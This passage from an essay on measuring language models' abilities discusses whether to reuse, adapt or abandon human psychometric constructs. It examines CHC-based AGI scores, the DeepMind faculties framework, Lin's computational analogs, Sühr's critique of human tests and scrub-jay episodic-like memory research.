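A general factor can exist across models even if different abilities depend on separate neurons, since more training can improve all of those neurons at once. People also have abilities that correlate but can be damaged separately.

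Researchers could also use the overlap data to test Thomson's sampling theory, which predicts stronger correlations between tests that share more elements. They could count the important neurons that each pair of the 46 tasks shares inside a model, then check whether pairs with more overlap also correlate more strongly across models of similar size.

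## Arguments for reusing, adapting or abandoning human construct theories

Psychologists built their theories of ability to explain differences between people, and the evidence from language models only partly fits those theories. Some researchers keep the human constructs as they are, some redefine them for machines, and others want new constructs and tests.

### Reusing the human map

The case for reuse is that psychologists have tested theories of human ability for more than a century, and nobody has a comparable theory for machines. A human theory also fixes in advance which abilities count. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that CHC theory's list of abilities predates the AI systems, so nobody can quietly drop the ones on which a system does badly.

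Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, used CHC theory to define artificial general intelligence (AGI). By their definition, an AI system qualifies if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Kevin McGrew, one of the main developers of CHC theory, is a co-author. The definition covers ten abilities, each worth 10 points:

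| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| AGI score | 27% | 57% |

Adding up the points assumes that strength in one ability makes up for weakness in any other. A system with full marks on nine abilities and none on long-term storage scores 90%, and so does a system with 9 points out of 10 on each. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to this assumption. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the total can mislead, and recommend publishing all ten scores. They also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, which suggests a different formula, such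 as using the lowest of the ten scores as the total. Under that formula GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero, whereas adding up the points puts GPT-5 more than halfway to AGI.

The equal weights don't come from CHC theory either. In people, some broad abilities are much more closely related to *g* than others, and fluid reasoning is often hard to distinguish from *g*. Weights based on *g* loadings would therefore count reasoning more than speed. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and say other weights could be reasonable.

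The weights within each ability also affect the scores. Of the 10 points for working memory, 2 are for text, 2 for sounds, 4 for images and video, and 2 for combinations of these. GPT-4 earned only the 2 text points because it could not process images or sound, so its working memory score mostly reflects that limitation. It also lost all 20 points for visual and auditory processing for the same reason, which brings the total lost to 28. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher, and at least 12 of those points came from handling images and sound. A test of visual memory can tell us about a person's memory because we can usually assume that the person can see, but we can't assume this of a language model.

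One could object that the whole exercise fails because CHC models fit language models' scores so badly. But this depends on what kind of score the total is. Sühr and colleagues describe two ways of connecting a construct with its indicators:

reflective: score on test *i* = intercept + loading × construct + error

formative: construct = constant + Σ (weight × score on test *i*) + error

In a reflective model, the construct produces the scores, so the tests should correlate. The factor models that researchers fit to the scores of people and language models are reflective. In a formative model, the scores make up the construct, much as the prices of different goods make up a price index. The AGI score is formative. It doesn't require the ten abilities to correlate, so a badly fitting factor model doesn't refute it.

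However, the evidence for CHC theory comes from correlations between people's test scores. It supports treating the ten abilities as distinct in people, but it gives no reason to think that their sum measures anything in a machine.

CHC theory also leaves designers more freedom than the argument about a fixed list suggests. As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes, Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities from a list of 16 that McGrew had published. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also builds a score from CHC theory, but gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability:

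generality = 0.5 × average cognitive score + 0.5 × sensorimotor score

A system with perfect cognitive scores and no sensorimotor ability would score 0.5 under this formula. The AGI score gives no weight to motor skills or touch.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind framework with eight basic faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. The framework avoids adding up the scores. Ryan Burnell also led the 2023 factor analysis of 29 models.

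Under the framework, evaluators give an AI system private tests of each faculty, then give the same tests, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They report the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. This improves on the AGI score because earlier efforts lack robust comparisons with human performance, as Burnell and colleagues point out. But the framework is still a plan. Good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition were largely missing when it appeared, and Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public competition to build them.

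Even without a total, what these percentages mean depends on how human abilities correlate. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the human median on all ten faculties can match at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately but not of all ten together. If the ten faculties were independent in people, only one person in 1,024 would be below the median on all of them, so a system just above every median would outperform very few people on all ten.

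Positive correlations between faculties make it more common for a person to score below the median on all ten. If scores are normally distributed and every pair of faculties correlates 0.5, about one person in 11 does. (Such scores can be modelled by drawing 11 independent numbers per person from the same normal distribution, one for each faculty and one shared, and subtracting the shared number from each of the others. All ten scores are then below the median only if the shared number is the largest of the 11.) So even with a human-like positive manifold, a system at the human median on every faculty would beat only about 9% of people on all ten.

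The two frameworks also classify some of the same constructs differently. Hendrycks and colleagues place theory of mind under on-the-spot reasoning and give it 2 points, while Burnell and colleagues place it under social cognition. Working memory is one of the ten main abilities in the first framework and one of six executive functions in the second. There is no single human classification to reuse, and neither of these is based on data from language models.

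Burnell and colleagues would probably accept much of this. They call their list a starting point and define each faculty by what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. They also suggest that the distinction between short-term and long-term memory may be irrelevant to AI, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues score working memory and long-term storage separately. Still, a single percentage for "executive functions" is informative only if models' scores on the underlying tasks correlate, and studies of models have mostly not found such clusters of tasks.

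### Adapting a construct to the machine

Lin proposes a middle course, the "computational analog", a redefined construct that keeps the theoretical role of the human one but allows for a different mechanism. An analog of anxiety, for example, might consist of hesitant answers, more expressions of uncertainty and more negative language, with no claim that the model feels threatened.

One danger is that almost anything can count as an analog of a human construct. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin suggests that conscientiousness in a model might appear as careful instruction-following or neatly structured output. A model that answered everything in bullet points would then look conscientious even if it often got facts wrong. Lin lists as an open question how to show that an analog is more than a new label for patterns in text.

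Working memory is a better candidate because psychologists have specified its role more precisely, including its relation to reasoning. Lin does not work through this example, but an analog for language models could be the ability to track a changing situation without writing down the steps. Repeating a list that is still in the input would not count.

Lin's "dual-validity" framework asks both what a score means and whether an experiment supports conclusions about causes. Applied to this analog, it would call for several kinds of evidence:

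- Content: the test includes different kinds of tracking, such as running totals, objects that move between boxes, and pairings that change.
- Reliability: scores stay similar when researchers reword the instructions or change the answer format.
- Response process: the model keeps an updated record of the situation and uses it to answer.
- Internal structure: tracking tasks correlate more with each other than with single-step arithmetic.
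- Relations to other measures: among models of similar size, better tracking goes with better reasoning.
- Causal inference: accuracy falls when the number of things to track rises and the length and wording of the problem stay the same.

Existing studies provide little evidence that human constructs carry over to language models. Models' scores on running-total tasks predicted their tool use no better than their scores on single-step arithmetic did. The studies that compared working-memory tasks with reasoning tested too few models to settle whether the two are related.

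The response process is the hardest to establish. In the problem where Ana starts with 12 points, gains 6, gives away 3 and loses 2, a model can reach 13 by updating the total at each step or by adding everything up at the end. To tell these apart, researchers could look for the part of the network that represents the total after the first step, change that total from 18 to 20, and see whether the answer becomes 15. If it stayed at 13, the model probably wasn't relying on that running total. Lin requires this kind of intervention only for claims that a model shares a mechanism with people, but it would be valuable for the analog too, because without it "keeping track" may just mean getting the right answer.

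The choice of role also depends on which theory of working memory one accepts. If controlled attention is central, as Engle and colleagues proposed, the tests should include many irrelevant updates for the model to ignore. If the central function is temporarily linking items together, the tests should focus more on changing which items are paired. Psychologists haven't settled which theory is right for people, so two reasonable analogs could give different results.

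Lin's rules for naming are a sensible safeguard against the jingle fallacy, the mistake of assuming that two things are the same because they have the same name. Under these rules, researchers start with a label for the behaviour itself, such as "state-tracking accuracy". They can call it "working-memory-analogous" once they have argued for a specific theoretical connection, and they reserve plain "working memory" for cases where they have shown measurement equivalence with people.

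Researchers can also keep the names of human abilities without relying on correlations across models, by rating how much of each ability a task demands, as Zhou and colleagues did in 2025. In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) did something similar for mathematics but recorded only whether a question needs an ability, not how much. A language model tagged the questions in three benchmarks with 35 abilities, such as algebra and multi-step problem solving, and experts checked a sample of the tags. The researchers then used the answers of 41 models to estimate each model's level on every ability and predict its answers to new questions.

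For pairs of questions where a model got one right and one wrong, the predictions gave the higher chance of success to the one it got right 80 to 89% of the time within a benchmark and 77 to 86% across benchmarks. Guessing would give 50%. The predictions are useful, but they don't show that the 35 abilities are distinct. Nineteen of the abilities had enough questions to compare across all three benchmarks. For 14 of these, the estimates correlated above 0.5 between every pair of benchmarks, but a single general ability in mathematics could produce the same result.

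### Abandoning human tests

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests for AI instead. They compare the current practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead.

Their argument starts from how psychologists make a test. Psychologists propose a set of traits, write items for a particular population, give the items to a sample of that population and use factor analysis to check that each item loads on the intended trait. They revise the items until the test works. Its scores then have a known meaning and can support predictions, but only for that population.

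The factor loadings of a human test are estimated from people's answers, so they may not apply to a language model. The trait the test measures may not apply either, because psychologists derived it from the behaviour of people, who have bodies and social lives. A model that takes the test still gets a score, but Sühr and colleagues call it an "ontological error" to treat this score as a measurement of the human trait without validating the test again for models.

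Sühr and colleagues illustrate this with a questionnaire item about being inventive. Among 470 people, the item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait accounted for 36% of the variance in answers. Across 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, or about 6% of the variance. This is a poor comparison, because it sets differences between people against differences between runs of one model. If one person took the questionnaire 100 times, the loading might be just as weak. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable, but still conclude that the item cannot measure GPT-4's personality.

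The word "ontological" is also too strong. An ontological error would be attributing to models a trait they cannot have, but Sühr and colleagues accept that nobody can prove that models lack personality. They show that the usual evidence is inadequate, which is important but doesn't establish an ontological error. It also doesn't justify ending all use of human tests on models, because researchers have to give a test to models to find out whether it works for them.

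The criticism is stronger for total scores. MMLU contains 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so the same percentage improvement raises the total nearly six times as much in law as in chemistry. Sühr and colleagues find it absurd to say that training a model on legal questions raises its general intelligence, yet that is what a simple average implies if it is read as a measure of general intelligence. The AGI score has the same problem whenever a developer improves one of its ten abilities.

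What should replace human tests is much less clear. Sühr and colleagues leave open whether a model is an individual or a population, what a representative sample of models would be, and which traits usefully distinguish models. They also suggest that models may change too quickly for anyone to define a population, in which case researchers would need methods that work without one. Sühr and colleagues do not describe any such methods.

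### Whether new constructs would do better

New constructs would face the same sampling problem. To show that two AI-specific traits are distinct, researchers would still need correlations across a well-defined set of models.

*Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) proposes describing AI systems on eight dimensions, including calibration (whether confidence matches accuracy), resistance to suggestion and stability across contexts. These are probably more useful to someone deploying a chatbot than a working memory score. But psychologists also study calibration and suggestibility in people, so the list adapts human constructs as much as it replaces them. One dimension, "drift monitoring", sounds more like something evaluators do than a trait of a model.

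Another difficulty is that validating a construct can take decades. Sühr and colleagues use working memory to show how researchers establish that a construct exists. Psychologists began proposing in 1974 that working memory was more than short-term memory, and Engle and colleagues were still separating the two in 1999. If a construct for language models also took 25 years to validate, every model in the original sample would be obsolete by then.

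Sühr and colleagues' partial answer is that researchers can experiment on models in ways they cannot on people. They can change a model's training data, or train all the models on the same kind of task before testing them so that familiarity with the task matters less. Experiments on a single model do not require a population, but their results may not apply to other models.

Abandoning human tests would also make it harder to compare models with people. People could take the new tests, but psychologists already know how scores on human tests relate to age, education and job performance, and they would have to study these relationships afresh for any new test.

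Requiring language models' abilities to be structured like those of humans may itself be a bias. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin use the term "Artificial Mind Blindness" for the failure to recognise psychological organisation in a system because it differs from biological cognition. A model could be excellent at both tracking changes and solving new problems even if the two abilities were uncorrelated across models.

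Hendrycks and colleagues arguably show some of this bias when they call long context windows a "contortion" that makes up for missing long-term memory. If a system can do a month's work from its notes, it is not obvious why it should be judged against a more human kind of memory. Their better argument is that this workaround takes a lot of computation and fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. Researchers can test those claims without assuming that human memory is the right standard.

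But not every demand for human-like structure is biased. Sühr and colleagues argue that a test of "machine intelligence" should correlate strongly with indicators of the human trait, because readers will understand "intelligence" in its human sense. This requirement is fair when the claim is that a model has the human construct, but it doesn't apply when the claim is only that the model solves certain problems.

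### How animal psychologists borrowed constructs

Psychologists who study animals have faced a similar choice for over a century. Lin mentions Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its handler's involuntary movements. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed this in 1907 by having people ask questions they did not know the answers to, which the horse usually got wrong. This test removed the handler's cues as an explanation for correct answers, and psychologists could use it without first deciding whether a horse could have mathematical ability. Altered false-belief stories similarly help remove other explanations for language models' correct answers.

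Later work on memory in birds looks very much like adaptation. Episodic memory is memory for particular past events, and in people it usually means consciously recalling them. Because birds cannot report what they recall, Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson tested in 1998 whether scrub jays remember what food they hid, where and how long ago. The jays preferred worms to peanuts when they had hidden the food a few hours earlier. After about five days, jays that had learned that worms rot looked for the peanuts instead.

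Clayton and Dickinson called this "episodic-like" memory. By using this name, they kept the part of the construct they could test and made no claim about conscious experience. Other researchers could still argue about how similar episodic-like memory is to episodic memory.

The comparison with jays favours adapting constructs, but language models are harder cases for two reasons. Jays and people are both vertebrates with partly similar brains, which gives some reason to expect similar mechanisms, and language models have no such relation to us. A language model may also have trained on the test, its answers and many descriptions of how people remember, so human-like behaviour is weaker evidence of a human-like process than it is in jays.

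### Which approach suits which purpose

Human constructs are least necessary for predicting performance, and researchers can drop them for this purpose with little loss. A factor or a set of task ratings works if it predicts results on new tasks and new models, whatever it is called. Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's results on agent tasks from components that were not based on any theory of human ability, while grouping tasks by human ability in *CogBattery* barely improved predictions. For a particular job, Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system on the actual work as well.

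Comparing models with people requires tests that both can take, so reusing human tests is the natural choice. How much validation they need depends on the claim. The claim that a system solves more matrix puzzles than 80% of adults requires a good sample of adults and equal conditions. Equal conditions can be difficult to arrange. For example, a test of historical facts measures search rather than memory if the system looks up the answers online. The claim that the system has better fluid reasoning than 80% of adults also requires evidence of measurement invariance. The profiles that Burnell and colleagues propose could support claims about test performance fairly soon, but claims about underlying abilities are much further off.

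Adaptation is the most useful of the three approaches for explaining mechanisms. Researchers can use a human construct to decide what to look for inside a model and to predict what should happen when they change it. The neurons that Han, Andreas and colleagues identified largely divided along the lines of human brain networks, and researchers with no theory of human cognition would have had less reason to look for that division. But the construct has to remain a hypothesis. If changing the running total inside a network never affected its answers, researchers should stop calling the ability "working-memory-analogous" and describe only what the model does.
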